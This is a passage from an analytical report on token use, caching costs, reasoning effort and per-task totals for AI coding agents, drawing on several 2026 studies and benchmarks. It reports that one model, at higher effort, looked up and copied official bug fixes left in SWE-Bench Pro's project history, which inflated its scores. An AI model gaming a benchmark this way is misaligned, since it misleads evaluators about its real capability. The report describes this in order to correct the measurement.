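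The last row of the table suggests that the balance of costs is changing. Fable 5.2's cheaper cache reads would make fresh input the largest cost of the TraceLab work. A team running long sessions at these prices would spend more on expired caches and new tool results than on routine re-reading.

Two of the price ratios in Bai and colleagues' study don't match the list prices. For GPT-5, the study lists input at $1.25 per million tokens and cached input at $0.125, a ratio of 0.1, but its formula uses 0.2, which doubles the calculated cost of cached input. In discussing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the study also gives the price of output as roughly 80 times that of cache reads. That ratio matches GPT-5's prices of $10 and $0.125, but the ratio is 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other Claude models in SyFI's list.

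The study's formula for Claude may also count cache writes twice. It subtracts cache reads from total input to get uncached input, then adds a separate charge for cache writes. If the total already includes the writes, the formula charges for them once as uncached input and again as cache writes. The study's results suggest that the total does include them, because its counts of uncached input and cache writes rise and fall together, whereas in the engineer's log cache writes outnumber uncached input by 288 to 1. Removing a double count would lower the cost of fresh input, so cache reads would remain the largest cost for Sonnet 4.5. These problems affect the study's dollar amounts but not its total token counts.

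### What a cached token requires of a machine

A cached token takes up memory for as long as the server keeps it. The amount depends on the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value width × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. The key-value width is how many numbers each key or value contains at one layer.

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, has 36 layers and a key-value width of 1,024, and it normally stores each number in 2 bytes. One token therefore takes 2 × 36 × 1,024 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or 144 KiB, the figure that Chen and colleagues use to compare workloads. At that rate, the 119,000 cached tokens of a median TraceLab step would fill 17.5 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's own 8 billion parameters at the same precision. (Qwen3-8B can't take in a context that long, so this only shows the scale.)

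A larger model doesn't always need more memory for its cache. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b has a key-value width of 512, and only 12 of its layers store the whole context, while the others store only a short stretch of recent tokens. Each additional token takes 2 × 12 × 512 × 2 = 24,576 bytes, a sixth of what Qwen3-8B needs, and 119,000 tokens take 2.9 gigabytes. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish these details for their commercial models, so outsiders can't calculate the equivalent figure for Claude Opus or GPT-5.5.

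Caches expire because stored text takes up memory. SyFI simulated different time limits on the TraceLab sessions. With a one-minute limit, the hit rate was 85.4%, and waiting sessions used 0.74 times as much memory as sessions in which a model was writing. With a five-minute limit, the hit rate was about 94%, and waiting sessions used 1.9 times as much memory as writing sessions. With a one-hour limit, the hit rate was 98.6% and the memory ratio was 5.07. Providers can move stored text from the processor's own memory to cheaper memory or disks, but they must load it back before the model can continue.

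Cached tokens also cost time and energy whenever the model writes. The model generates one token at a time, and for each one it reads the keys and values of the whole context. For a context of T tokens and an output of m tokens, the number of stored tokens it reads is:

reads = m × T + m(m − 1)/2

The second term covers the output, which grows as the model writes. In the median TraceLab step, T is 119,875 and m is 214, which gives 25.7 million reads. At Qwen3-8B's 144 KiB per token, the machine would have to move 3.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor, moves at most 3.35 terabytes per second, so these reads alone would take it more than a second. Under the price list, each cached token is billed once per step, however many tokens the model writes.

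Vartziotis and colleagues tested this effect on three open-weight models. They sent each prompt twice, so that the second run could use the cache, and varied the context from about 500 tokens to as many as 93,000. The time per output token rose almost linearly with context length. At 93,000 tokens, reading the context took 45% of the time per output token for gpt-oss-20b and 68% for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 1% to 3% at about 1,000 tokens.

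Caching cut the initial processing time for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B on their second runs to between 0.2% and 9% of what it was on the first, but the median time per output token stayed within 2% of the first run's. Llama's results provide little evidence about caching because the shared server kept reloading the model and losing its cache.

### Ten weeks of one engineer's work

The log that Vartziotis and colleagues published in November 2026 shows how cached context builds up. It covers 42 Claude Code sessions and 752 tasks between June 9 and August 18, on three software products, two research projects and one customer project. The engineer chose among versions of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as usual. The researchers selected the project folders afterwards and left out those with fewer than about a million tokens, so heavier use is overrepresented in the log.

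The share of cache reads, 94.8% overall, ranged from 86.6% in the smallest project, which had only 58 calls, to 95.7% in the largest.

The researchers divided each session of at least 20 calls into ten equal parts. The average call read 70,000 cached tokens in the first part and 372,000 in the last, a 5.3-fold increase. Within single tasks of at least ten calls, the increase was only 1.4-fold. Long sessions have more influence on these averages, and the increases fall to 3.8-fold and 1.3-fold if every session and task counts equally.

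A session's first call had a median of 31,300 tokens, about 50% more than the 20,000 assumed in the worked example. Each later task inherited a median of 88,400 more, so most of the context at the start of a later task was left over from earlier ones. As a result, even simple questions used many tokens. The median task in which the engineer asked the agent to explain something used 182,000 tokens, although nearly three quarters of these tasks involved no tools. The researchers estimate that starting a fresh session for every task would have cut energy use by up to about 60%.

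The researchers estimated that energy use with two methods. EcoLogits, a software library, estimates processor energy from output tokens, not input tokens. The researchers' own hybrid method adds the energy for processing fresh input and for reading the whole context each time the model writes a token. They also ran the hybrid method two other ways, once leaving out cached tokens and once treating them all as fresh. Their typical request had 804 fresh, 153,355 cached and 389 output tokens.

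| Method | Typical request | Whole log |
|---|---|---|
| EcoLogits | 0.71 Wh | 9.9 kWh |
| Hybrid, cached tokens left out | 0.66 Wh | 36.8 kWh |
| Hybrid, cached tokens read but not processed again | 11.5 Wh | 248 kWh |
| Hybrid, no caching | 30.1 Wh | 456 kWh |

The main comparison is between about 250 kWh and about 10 kWh for the same work, a 25-fold difference. Reading the context while writing accounts for about 90% of the hybrid estimate. By that method, caching saves 46% of the energy, far less than the 90% discount on cached tokens in SyFI's price list.

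Nobody has validated either method against measured energy for requests with long cached contexts. The researchers compared the model behind the hybrid method with measurements only for uncached requests of 500 input and 500 output tokens, and it was off by 5% to 27%. The contexts in the log are hundreds of times longer. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of its models, and uncertainty about their size alone makes the estimate range from 105 to 585 kWh.

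The hybrid figure is probably too high because, under one reading of the formula, it assumes more energy per bit of memory traffic than an H100 would use at full power. At the H100's rate, the lower estimate falls from 105 kWh to 33 kWh. A model designed like gpt-oss-20b would also need fewer reads than the method assumes. The EcoLogits figure is probably too low for an agent with a long context, because it leaves out work that the timing experiment detected directly. Over the log's billion tokens, the hybrid estimate averages 0.25 kWh per million tokens and the EcoLogits estimate 0.01 kWh.

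## How many tokens does reasoning add?

Reasoning made up about 0.14% of the tokens that Codex processed in TraceLab. Its indirect effects can be much larger. Reasoning that stays in the context becomes input at every later step, and how much a model reasons can also affect how many steps it takes.

Reasoning tokens are text that a model writes to work through a problem before it answers or calls a tool. Users usually can't read them, but according to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, they still take up space in the context window and are billed as output. One response may contain from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Anthropic calls reasoning "thinking", and Claude 5 and later models do it by default. The text stays hidden unless a developer asks for a summary.

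### 170 reasoning tokens per step

In SyFI's data, reasoning made up 41% of Codex's output tokens (36.8 million of 90.1 million). An average Codex step had 170 reasoning tokens, 246 tokens of other output and about 122,000 tokens of input. SyFI couldn't do the same count for Claude Code's logs, because they don't separate reasoning from other output.

Reasoning accounts for a larger share of the cost than of the tokens. The 36.8 million reasoning tokens would cost about $1,100 at GPT-5.5's output price of $30 per million, or about $550 at GPT-5.4's price of $15. SyFI estimates that all the Codex work would cost about $17,800, so reasoning probably accounted for 3% to 6% of the total.

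Reasoning also takes time, because a model can process many input tokens at once but generates its output one token at a time. Codex's median generation speed was 61.3 tokens per second, not counting the wait before the first token. At that speed, Codex's reasoning would have taken about 167 hours, or roughly 15% of the 1,140 or so hours that Claude Code and Codex together spent generating.

When a model answers in a single response, reasoning accounts for most of the cost. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) analyzes benchmark runs with reasoning switched on and reports that the median share of cost spent on reasoning is 94.7%. But an agent spends far more on input than on reasoning. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), Sun, Kwon and colleagues examined five models' runs on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. At every setting they plotted, input made up 69% to 91% of the cost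 and reasoning made up at most 15%.

### What happens to old reasoning?

If a model writes r reasoning tokens at each of n steps and they all stay in the context, the tokens spent on writing and re-reading them are:

reasoning total = r · n(n + 1)/2

At 170 tokens per step, a 50-step job produces 8,500 tokens of reasoning. The model rereads earlier reasoning at each later step, which adds 208,250 input tokens. Together, these make up about 7% of the 3.17 million tokens in the worked example.

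The default rules differ mainly in what happens when the user sends another request. *Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) collects the rules for several models, and the providers' own pages cover newer models.

| Models | Default for reasoning from earlier requests |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | drop |
| GPT-5.6 | keep, with a setting to drop it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | drop |
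| Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | keep, and bill it as input |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | keep, if the earlier context is unchanged |
| Qwen3.6 (open weights) | drop, with a switch to keep it |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved towards keeping reasoning from earlier requests. OpenAI advises developers to keep all of it when a task's goals and assumptions stay the same, and to drop it when it's no longer relevant. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a stricter rule for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. If a developer edits the instructions, tools or messages before a block of thinking, the call fails unless the developer has chosen to have the block removed. The rule is meant to stop people extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models. Anthropic warns that removing the blocks can significantly increase output tokens.

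TraceLab may show the effect of the older OpenAI rule. When a user sent a new message, the context shrank in 31% of cases in Codex but only 1.7% in Claude Code. SyFI doesn't give a cause, but all the main Codex models in the trace came before GPT-5.6. Codex took about 12 steps per user message, enough to build up roughly 2,100 reasoning tokens. Dropping those tokens would explain many of the reductions.

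The choice of rule makes little difference within one request but matters more over a session. Suppose a session has ten requests of 12 steps each, with 170 reasoning tokens per step. If the provider drops reasoning at each new request, the model re-reads 112,200 reasoning tokens in total. If the provider keeps it all, the model re-reads 1.21 million, about 8% of the input that the worked example's agent would read in 120 steps.

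Keeping reasoning in the context doesn't always mean more processing. In an example from Wisznia and colleagues, the context holds a 16,000-token task, 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token action. The next call adds 500 tokens of new input, and the model writes 100 tokens.

| | Keep the reasoning | Drop the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens in the next call | 18,600 | 16,600 |
| Tokens processed, if the server stored the model's earlier output | 600 | 700 |
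| Tokens processed, if it stored only the earlier input | 2,700 | 700 |

Dropping the reasoning changes the text before the action, so the server has to process the action again, which adds 100 tokens of processing in the second row. In the third row, keeping the reasoning takes more processing than dropping it, because the server has to process all 2,000 reasoning tokens again. The third row better represents Claude and GPT-5.5, for which the server seems to mostly discard the stored results for the model's own output. The server reprocesses the reasoning only once and can then read it from the cache.

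These counts assume the model writes the same text whether or not it can see its earlier reasoning, but it often doesn't. Wisznia and colleagues reran agents from the same starting points with and without that reasoning. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, Qwen3-8B needed 1.74 times as much computation without it, assuming the server cached the model's output. Almost all of the increase came from changes in what the model wrote. In one trace, an agent restated a plan it could no longer see. With only input cached, keeping and dropping the reasoning needed about the same amount of computation. With no caching, dropping it needed about a third as much as keeping it.

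Removing earlier reasoning also had mixed effects on results. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, it lowered four models' accuracy by 9 to 23 percentage points. But on ScienceWorld, gpt-oss-20b solved 20 of 88 tasks without its earlier reasoning and 3 with it. These experiments removed reasoning after every call, which discards more than removing it only between requests. They also used short runs and models of at most 32 billion parameters.

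### Effort settings

Most providers let users choose how much a model reasons, with settings that run from "none" or "low" up to "xhigh" or "max". Sun and colleagues tested eight models at their different settings. Their tests included Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks, and 44 problems from SWE-Bench Pro. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of these models solved.

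| Model and test | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh or max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terminal-Bench | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Kimi K3, Terminal-Bench | – | 77.5 | – | 80.9 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-Bench Pro | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, SWE-Bench Pro | 50.0 | 56.8 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 50.0 |
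| Kimi K3, SWE-Bench Pro | – | 54.5 | – | 52.3 | 70.5 |

Each model tried each task once per setting. The margins of error are roughly 10 points either way on Terminal-Bench and 14 on SWE-Bench Pro, so most of the differences between neighboring settings could be due to chance. Luna's rise on Terminal-Bench is too large and steady to be due to chance.

The SWE-Bench Pro rows come from a corrected version of the test. In the original, the project's history still contained the official fix for each bug. Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. With the history removed, its xhigh score fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so some of the apparent benefit of high effort came from looking up the answer.

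Sun and colleagues report consumption in dollars, but prices per token don't change with effort, so changes in cost roughly match changes in token use. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. Output cost rose from about $0.10 to $0.64, which means about 6.4 times as many output tokens. Input cost rose from $0.17 to $0.60, or 3.5 times. The average number of calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and the square of that ratio is 3.7, so input grew about as much as the quadratic formula predicts.

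Looking up fixes doesn't fully explain the increase. In the corrected version, the highest reasoning setting still cost 1.8 to 26 times as much as the lowest, depending on the model. Higher effort cost much more even on tasks that low effort already solved, although according to OpenAI's guide, its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at any setting.

Cached input can grow even faster than output as reasoning effort rises. In Smékal's Kimi K3 runs, the average cost rose from $0.117 at low effort to $0.561 at maximum. Based on those costs and the published token shares, maximum effort used about 4.5 times as many output tokens as low effort, 6.7 times as many cached tokens and 6.4 times as many tokens overall. About 95% of the extra tokens were cached input.

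Token use can vary at the same effort setting, and developers implement these settings in different ways. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same 30 competition math problems five times with effort explicitly set to high and five times with the setting left out, which also means high effort according to the documentation. Calls with the explicit setting cost 15% more on average, with no detectable difference in accuracy.

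### Can more reasoning save steps?

Extra reasoning might help a model plan better and finish in fewer steps, which could save more input tokens than the reasoning adds. Suppose the agent in the 50-step example writes 1,000 more reasoning tokens at each step and they stay in the context. It uses fewer than the original 3.17 million tokens only if it finishes in 41 steps or fewer. At Claude Opus prices, it costs less only if it finishes in 32 or fewer, because output is much more expensive than cached input.

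Turning reasoning on can reduce an agent's total cost. On the tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. Its input charges were 12 times as high without reasoning as at low effort, and its total cost was 4.6 times as high.

Raising the effort further increased Sol's calls instead, and it made almost twice as many at xhigh as at low. This is partly because models check their work more at high effort. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings, the average number of checking actions rose from 6.6 to 12.3.

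Turning reasoning off can also lower the cost. With reasoning off, Sol solved one SWE-Bench Pro problem in 15 calls for $0.19. With reasoning set to xhigh, it took 27 calls and $1.00, and it did much of the same work before finding the official fix and copying it.

These comparisons cover only tasks that a model solved at every setting, which are the easier ones. On a harder task, extra reasoning could save tokens by avoiding a failed run and a second attempt. For easy tasks, the evidence supports using some reasoning but not the maximum.

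### Cheaper tokens, more expensive tasks

Some models reason so much more than others that they can cost more per task despite a lower price per token. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of questions, including math, science, programming and general knowledge. They ranked the models by listed price (the price of a million input tokens plus the price of a million output tokens) and compared that ranking with what each model actually cost.

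The first version of the study, from March 2026, compared pairs of models 252 times. In 55 of those comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower listed price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash was listed at 78% less than GPT-5.2 but cost 22% more across all the questions.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Reasoning tokens | 34.1 million | 208.7 million |
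| Cost of reasoning | $477 | $626 |
| Total cost | $527 | $643 |

Gemini wrote six times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5.2, but its output price was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's. On one math problem that both models answered correctly, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749, though their visible answers were almost the same length.

To test whether reasoning caused the reversals, Chen and colleagues recalculated the costs without charging for reasoning tokens. The average number of reversals per question set fell by 70%, from 6.1 to 1.8, so reasoning was the main cause but not the only one.

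The largest reversal was a factor of 28, between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on the MMLU-Pro question set. Gemini 3 Flash was reasoning, but Claude Haiku 4.5 seems not to have been. The factor on the same questions was 6.2 between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which were both reasoning.

The first version tested only single responses, but a revision in May 2026 added agent tasks. According to Moon, the revised version found reversals in about a third of 336 comparisons. The amount of reasoning still caused the reversals in single responses, and in agent tasks the number of turns and the size of the context also contributed.

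## How many tokens does one task take?

A single task takes from about 7,000 tokens, for a very small model solving data-analysis problems, to 877 million, for one software project. Averages are much higher than the typical total because a few very long jobs use most of the tokens.

### Everyday requests

TraceLab's sessions averaged 9.2 requests, for a total of about 39,200. Dividing the trace's token totals by 39,200 gives 1.40 million input tokens and 4,760 output tokens per request. The cache supplied 1.34 million of those input tokens, and the other 60,000 were fresh. The average session took 12.9 million input tokens and 43,800 output tokens.

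A typical session is much smaller. SyFI reports a mean cost of $9.70 per session and a median of $0.61, and splits these costs into cached input, fresh input and output. The conversions to tokens below use the Claude Opus rates for each part, which are $0.50, $6.25 and $25 per million tokens, respectively. Only the means come directly from token counts.

| | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
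|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a request | $1.01 | $0.33 | $2.44 | $9.33 |
| Tokens in a request | 1.40 million | about 0.33 million | about 2.8 million | about 14 million |
| Cost of a session | $9.70 | $0.61 | $13.40 | $178 |
| Tokens in a session | 12.9 million | about 0.39 million | about 16 million | about 230 million |

The means provide a check on this method. Converting the mean costs the same way gives 1.25 million tokens per request and 12.0 million per session, which are 11% and 7% too low, probably because some of the work ran on cheaper models. The percentiles are rougher because SyFI calculated them separately for each part of the cost. Using the blended price of $0.73 per million tokens, which suits long sessions, would put the median session at 0.84 million tokens, about twice this method's estimate.

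The mean session costs 16 times as much as the median but uses about 33 times as many tokens, because short sessions cost more per token.

The median session and the median request use similar numbers of tokens, even though the median session takes about 16 steps and the median request only about two. The median session starts fresh and contains one request. Many requests, however, are brief follow-ups in long sessions, where two steps can use nearly as many tokens as a whole new job.

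In SyFI's second release, the mean session cost was also far higher than the median, at $11.80 compared with $0.79. The 8,058 sessions used 114.2 billion input tokens, an average of 14.2 million per session.

Vartziotis and colleagues used keywords in the prompts to sort their engineer's tasks by type. Refactoring tasks, which restructure code without changing what it does, used a median total of 835,000 tokens, compared with 166,000 for tasks that fitted no category. Only seven tasks counted as refactoring. The differences between types mostly reflect how many calls a task took and how late in a session it came.

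The mean over all the engineer's tasks was 1.33 million tokens, well above the median for any task type and close to TraceLab's 1.40 million. Output was even closer, at 4,850 tokens per task against TraceLab's 4,760. The engineer's tasks took fewer calls, averaging 5.0 against 8.8 steps in TraceLab, but each call had a longer context.

### Office work, customer service and brain recordings

Agents use far fewer tokens on short tasks with small tool results. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on the financial paperwork of construction companies. In one task, the agent looks up a project manager's estimate of the cost to finish a job, enters it in the accounting system and leaves it for a person to approve. DeepSeek-V3.1 used about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens over 200 runs, or roughly 51,000 tokens per run.

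Customer-service conversations are a little longer. *Think Before You Act* (2026) reports token counts for τ²-bench, a set of simulated service cases. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 64,600 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens on airline cases. On telecom cases, Opus 5.5 averaged 178,100 input tokens and 2,200 output tokens.

Token use can depend more on the model than on the task. *EEGAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on 1,072 problems in analyzing EEG data (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). Dividing each model's total by the number of problems gives 6,900 tokens per problem for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 558,000 for LongCat-2. Most of the difference comes from how many tool calls each model makes.

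Tasks outside programming can also use a very large number of tokens. In Vending-Bench, an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business. The individual decisions are simple, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) puts a run at more than 20 million tokens. That is about 400 times as many as a construction-finance run uses, so an agent's field is a poor guide to its token use.

### One bug fix or feature

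SWE-bench Verified is the closest thing to a standard unit of agent work, because each problem is a single bug report or feature request. Bai and colleagues measured an average of 4.17 million tokens per problem across eight models from 2025. With an average of about 154 input tokens for each output token, that is about 4.14 million input tokens and 27,000 output tokens.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used relatively few tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 used over 1.5 million more per problem than GPT-5. Bai and colleagues found that the models ranked in much the same order on 230 problems that every model solved and 100 that every model failed. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the problems it failed than on the ones it solved, whereas the two GPT models used less than half a million more. The researchers suggest that models keep searching and re-reading because they can't reliably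 detect when they can't solve a problem.

Newer models seem to use fewer tokens on the same problems. *Coding Agent Leaderboard v0.1.3*, from the software company Red Hat, lists current results for many combinations of model and agent program. It reports tokens per problem and tokens per solved problem, which is the total used on all problems, including failed ones, divided by the number solved.

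| Model and agent program | Problems solved | Tokens per problem | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode | 94.0% | 2.45 million | 2.61 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 86.8% | 1.59 million | 1.83 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenCode | 83.4% | 1.40 million | 1.68 million |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 79.8% | 1.61 million | 2.02 million |
| gpt-oss-120b in Pi | 23.4% | 0.18 million | 0.78 million |
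| Mistral Small 4 in Claude Code | 11.8% | 0.62 million | 5.29 million |

Mistral Small 4 looks economical per problem but is the most expensive of these six per solved problem.

Red Hat's token and cost figures are slightly inconsistent. It reports a cost of $0.79 per problem for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. At list prices, 1.59 million tokens would cost $0.80 even if all of them were cache reads, and a real run also includes fresh input and output, which cost more. Either Red Hat used lower prices or it counted some tokens twice, so the true token counts may be lower.

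Few reports split a task's tokens into all the classes. *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression* (2026) does so for an agent run on 260 long tasks. The average task took 2.69 million tokens: 2.60 million cached input, 48,700 uncached input, 25,400 reasoning and 12,400 other output. Reasoning made up two thirds of the output but less than 1% of all tokens. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) gives the same average per task for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a set of 260 tasks, so the two papers probably describe the same runs.

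### Current agents at different effort settings

The most recent measurements come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its index averages results from three equally weighted sets of tasks: changes to open-source projects, questions about how a body of code works, and Terminal-Bench 4.1, which covers command-line jobs from database repair to scientific computing. According to the company's *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the three sets contain 322 tasks, each agent attempts every task three times, and the token figures include cached input and reasoning.

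As of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* lists 28 combinations of model, effort setting and agent program. They use between 551,000 and 26.4 million tokens per task, and half use less than 5 million. The effort setting makes a large difference for the two leading models.

| Effort | Fable 5.2 in Claude Code: tokens | Fable 5.2: score | GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex: tokens | GPT-6.2 Astra: score |
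|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.64 million | 48 | 0.55 million | 36 |
| Medium | 1.90 million | 53 | 1.02 million | 49 |
| High | 5.12 million | 58 | 2.26 million | 52 |
| Xhigh | 9.75 million | 58 | 3.09 million | 53 |
| Max | 24.0 million | 56 | 4.67 million | 53 |

Fable 5.2 used 15 times as many tokens at maximum effort as at low effort, and its score peaked well below maximum effort. Weaker models don't necessarily use fewer tokens. Step 5 Preview averaged 24.5 million tokens per task, about the same as Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, and scored 36.

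The quadratic formula closely matches one of these results and underestimates another. At xhigh effort, Fable took an average of 94.7 calls per task. With the worked example's starting context and growth, the formula gives 9.7 million tokens for that many calls, and the measured total is 9.75 million. Astra at maximum effort took 51 calls, for which the formula gives 3.3 million tokens, but the measured total is 4.67 million. Using an average number of calls should give a low estimate, because the longest tasks add disproportionately to the total.

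A task's dollar cost can be a very misleading guide to its token use if the model is unknown. In the same list, GPT-6 Luna in Claude Code used 9.2 million tokens per task and cost $0.18, while Fable 5.2 at xhigh used 9.75 million and cost $15.47, about 86 times as much.

### Jobs of many hours

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) gives agents software projects that take them several hours. The median attempt used 7.6 million tokens, and the largest used 877.4 million, 115 times as many. At TraceLab's average of 154,000 input tokens per step, the largest attempt would have taken about 5,700 steps. All the attempts together used 36.3 billion input tokens and 192.7 million output tokens, so output was about 0.5% of the total. If the median attempt had the same share, about 40,000 of its tokens were output.

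Attempts that used more tokens didn't succeed more often on these projects. When attempts at the same task were ranked by token use, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth passed 8.3%. On one task, porting a program from one machine-learning library to another, successful attempts used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failed ones used about four times as many. Some agents got stuck in loops, including one that repeated an identical tool call 877 times in a row. If each call processed a context of 100,000 tokens, a loop of that length would use about 88 million tokens.

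Other long evaluations report only part of the total. In *Infrathon* (2026), agents tune the software that AI systems run on, within a fixed budget of processor hours. Its 150 runs averaged 1,355 actions and 243,000 tokens of visible output, which excludes input and hidden reasoning. Reasoning was 41% of output for Codex in TraceLab and 67% in the 260-task set, so the full output of an *Infrathon* run may be around 410,000 to 740,000 tokens. Input is harder to estimate. If each action took one call with 100,000 tokens of context, an agent would read about 136 million tokens per run.

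Long computer-use tasks use a similar number of tokens to long coding tasks. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), an agent with a Qwen model averaged 10.7 million tokens per task. Adding a manager and an auditor raised the average to 34.3 million.

Many long runs have no published token count. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, gives its agents time limits of up to eight hours, and *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) notes that no token counts are reported for CORAL, a system for long runs. That paper measures the length of research runs in total input and output tokens rather than hours, because several agents working in parallel can use much more computing than one agent in the same time. It also cites a comparison that includes coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens.

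### What the totals leave out

If an agent often fails, the average number of tokens per attempt understates how many it uses per completed task. Red Hat accounts for this by dividing the average by the success rate. This makes little difference for a model that solves nine problems in ten, but it would raise the average roughly tenfold at the pass rates in *SWE-Marathon*. The calculation also requires knowing which attempts succeeded. Benchmarks have tests for that, but a developer may have to read the code.

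An attempt's token total includes the tokens used on mistakes, which can make up most of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. In the worked example, 20 steps take 0.73 million input tokens and 80 steps take 7.1 million, almost ten times as many. A long run may therefore be due more to the agent's errors than to the size of the task.

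When a provider's safety system blocks an attempt, Artificial Analysis reruns it up to ten times. Its token averages cover three attempts per task, so they seem to leave out the tokens used by any attempt that a rerun replaced. They also leave out attempts with missing usage data. Sometimes a second model takes over after a refusal, and the average then includes tokens from both models.

Limits on time or money lower the average token count per task. An agent that runs out of time stops before using all the tokens it needed, but the average still counts its attempt as a full one. *CFAgentBench* lets users set a hard dollar limit, which has the same effect on runs that reach it.

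The largest gap in logs from everyday use is the tokens used by subagents. Vartziotis and colleagues found separate records for 106 subtasks that Claude Code had handed to subagents. These subtasks used 59.8 million tokens, but the main log showed only 6.0 million because it records just a subagent's last call. Each subtask averaged about 564,000 tokens, as much as a small request. Few tasks used subagents, so adding all the recovered tokens raises the engineer's average only from 1.33 million to 1.42 million per task. If an agent delegates most of its work, a count from the main log could miss most of the tokens.

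### Benchmark tasks start with an empty history

A benchmark gives the agent one well-defined problem in a new session. SyFI argues that such a problem corresponds to a single request in a real project, so replaying benchmarks understates how much context builds up over a session. One Terminal-Bench task, for example, is to implement a particular sampling algorithm. A developer would probably ask for that algorithm halfway through a larger job, with dozens of files and test results already in the context.

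From the engineer's log, Vartziotis and colleagues calculated that the agent would have read 76% fewer cached tokens if every task had started in a new session with the same calls. That would lower the average task from 1.33 million tokens to about 370,000. The real reduction would be smaller, because an agent in a new session would have to look up some of the information it had lost.

A benchmark problem starts without inherited context, but it still uses at least as many tokens as the average everyday request because it takes many more steps. The average everyday request in TraceLab uses 1.4 million tokens in about nine steps, with a long inherited context. Opus 4.8 uses 1.6 million on a SWE-bench problem, and the worked example would need about 34 steps from a fresh start to use that many. Benchmark totals are therefore a fair guide to self-contained jobs, such as an automated system that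 opens a new session for each bug report. They would be too low for a developer who does work of the same difficulty but keeps one session open all day.

### From a short request to many hours

The table lists single-agent figures in order of total tokens. "Measured" figures come directly from the source, "derived" figures come from dividing or combining reported token counts, and "converted" figures come from dollar amounts. Agent time excludes time spent waiting for a person.

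| Work | Source | Agent time | Total tokens | Cached input | Output | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction-finance task, DeepSeek-V3.1 | *CFAgentBench* | – | 51,000 | – | 1,500 | derived |
| Airline service case, Opus 4.6 | *Think Before You Act* | – | 66,000 | – | 1,500 | measured |
| Telecom service case, Opus 5.5 | *Think Before You Act* | – | 180,000 | – | 2,200 | measured |
| Median coding request | SyFI | 38 seconds | 0.33 million | 0.32 million | 1,200 | converted |
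| Median coding session | SyFI | about 5 minutes | 0.39 million | 0.34 million | 6,400 | converted |
| EEG problem, LongCat-2 | *EEGAgentBench* | – | 0.56 million | – | – | derived |
| Mean task in one engineer's log | Vartziotis and colleagues | – | 1.33 million | 1.26 million | 4,850 | derived |
| Mean coding request | SyFI | 4.3 minutes | 1.40 million | 1.34 million | 4,760 | derived |
| SWE-bench problem, Opus 4.8 | Red Hat | 5.3 minutes | 1.59 million | – | – | measured |
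| SWE-bench problem, GPT-5.5 | Red Hat | 4.7 minutes | 1.61 million | – | – | measured |
| Mean over 260 long tasks | *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression* | – | 2.69 million | 2.60 million | 37,800 | measured |
| SWE-bench problem, eight models from 2025 | Bai and colleagues | – | 4.17 million | – | 27,000 | measured; output derived |
| Coding index task, GPT-6.2 Astra at max | Artificial Analysis | 25 minutes | 4.67 million | 4.4 million | – | measured; cached derived |
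| Median multi-hour project | *SWE-Marathon* | hours | 7.6 million | – | 40,000 | measured; output derived |
| Coding index task, Fable 5.2 at xhigh | Artificial Analysis | 53 minutes | 9.75 million | 9.1 million | – | measured; cached derived |
| Long computer-use task, Qwen | *LongHorizon-Harness* | – | 10.7 million | – | – | measured |
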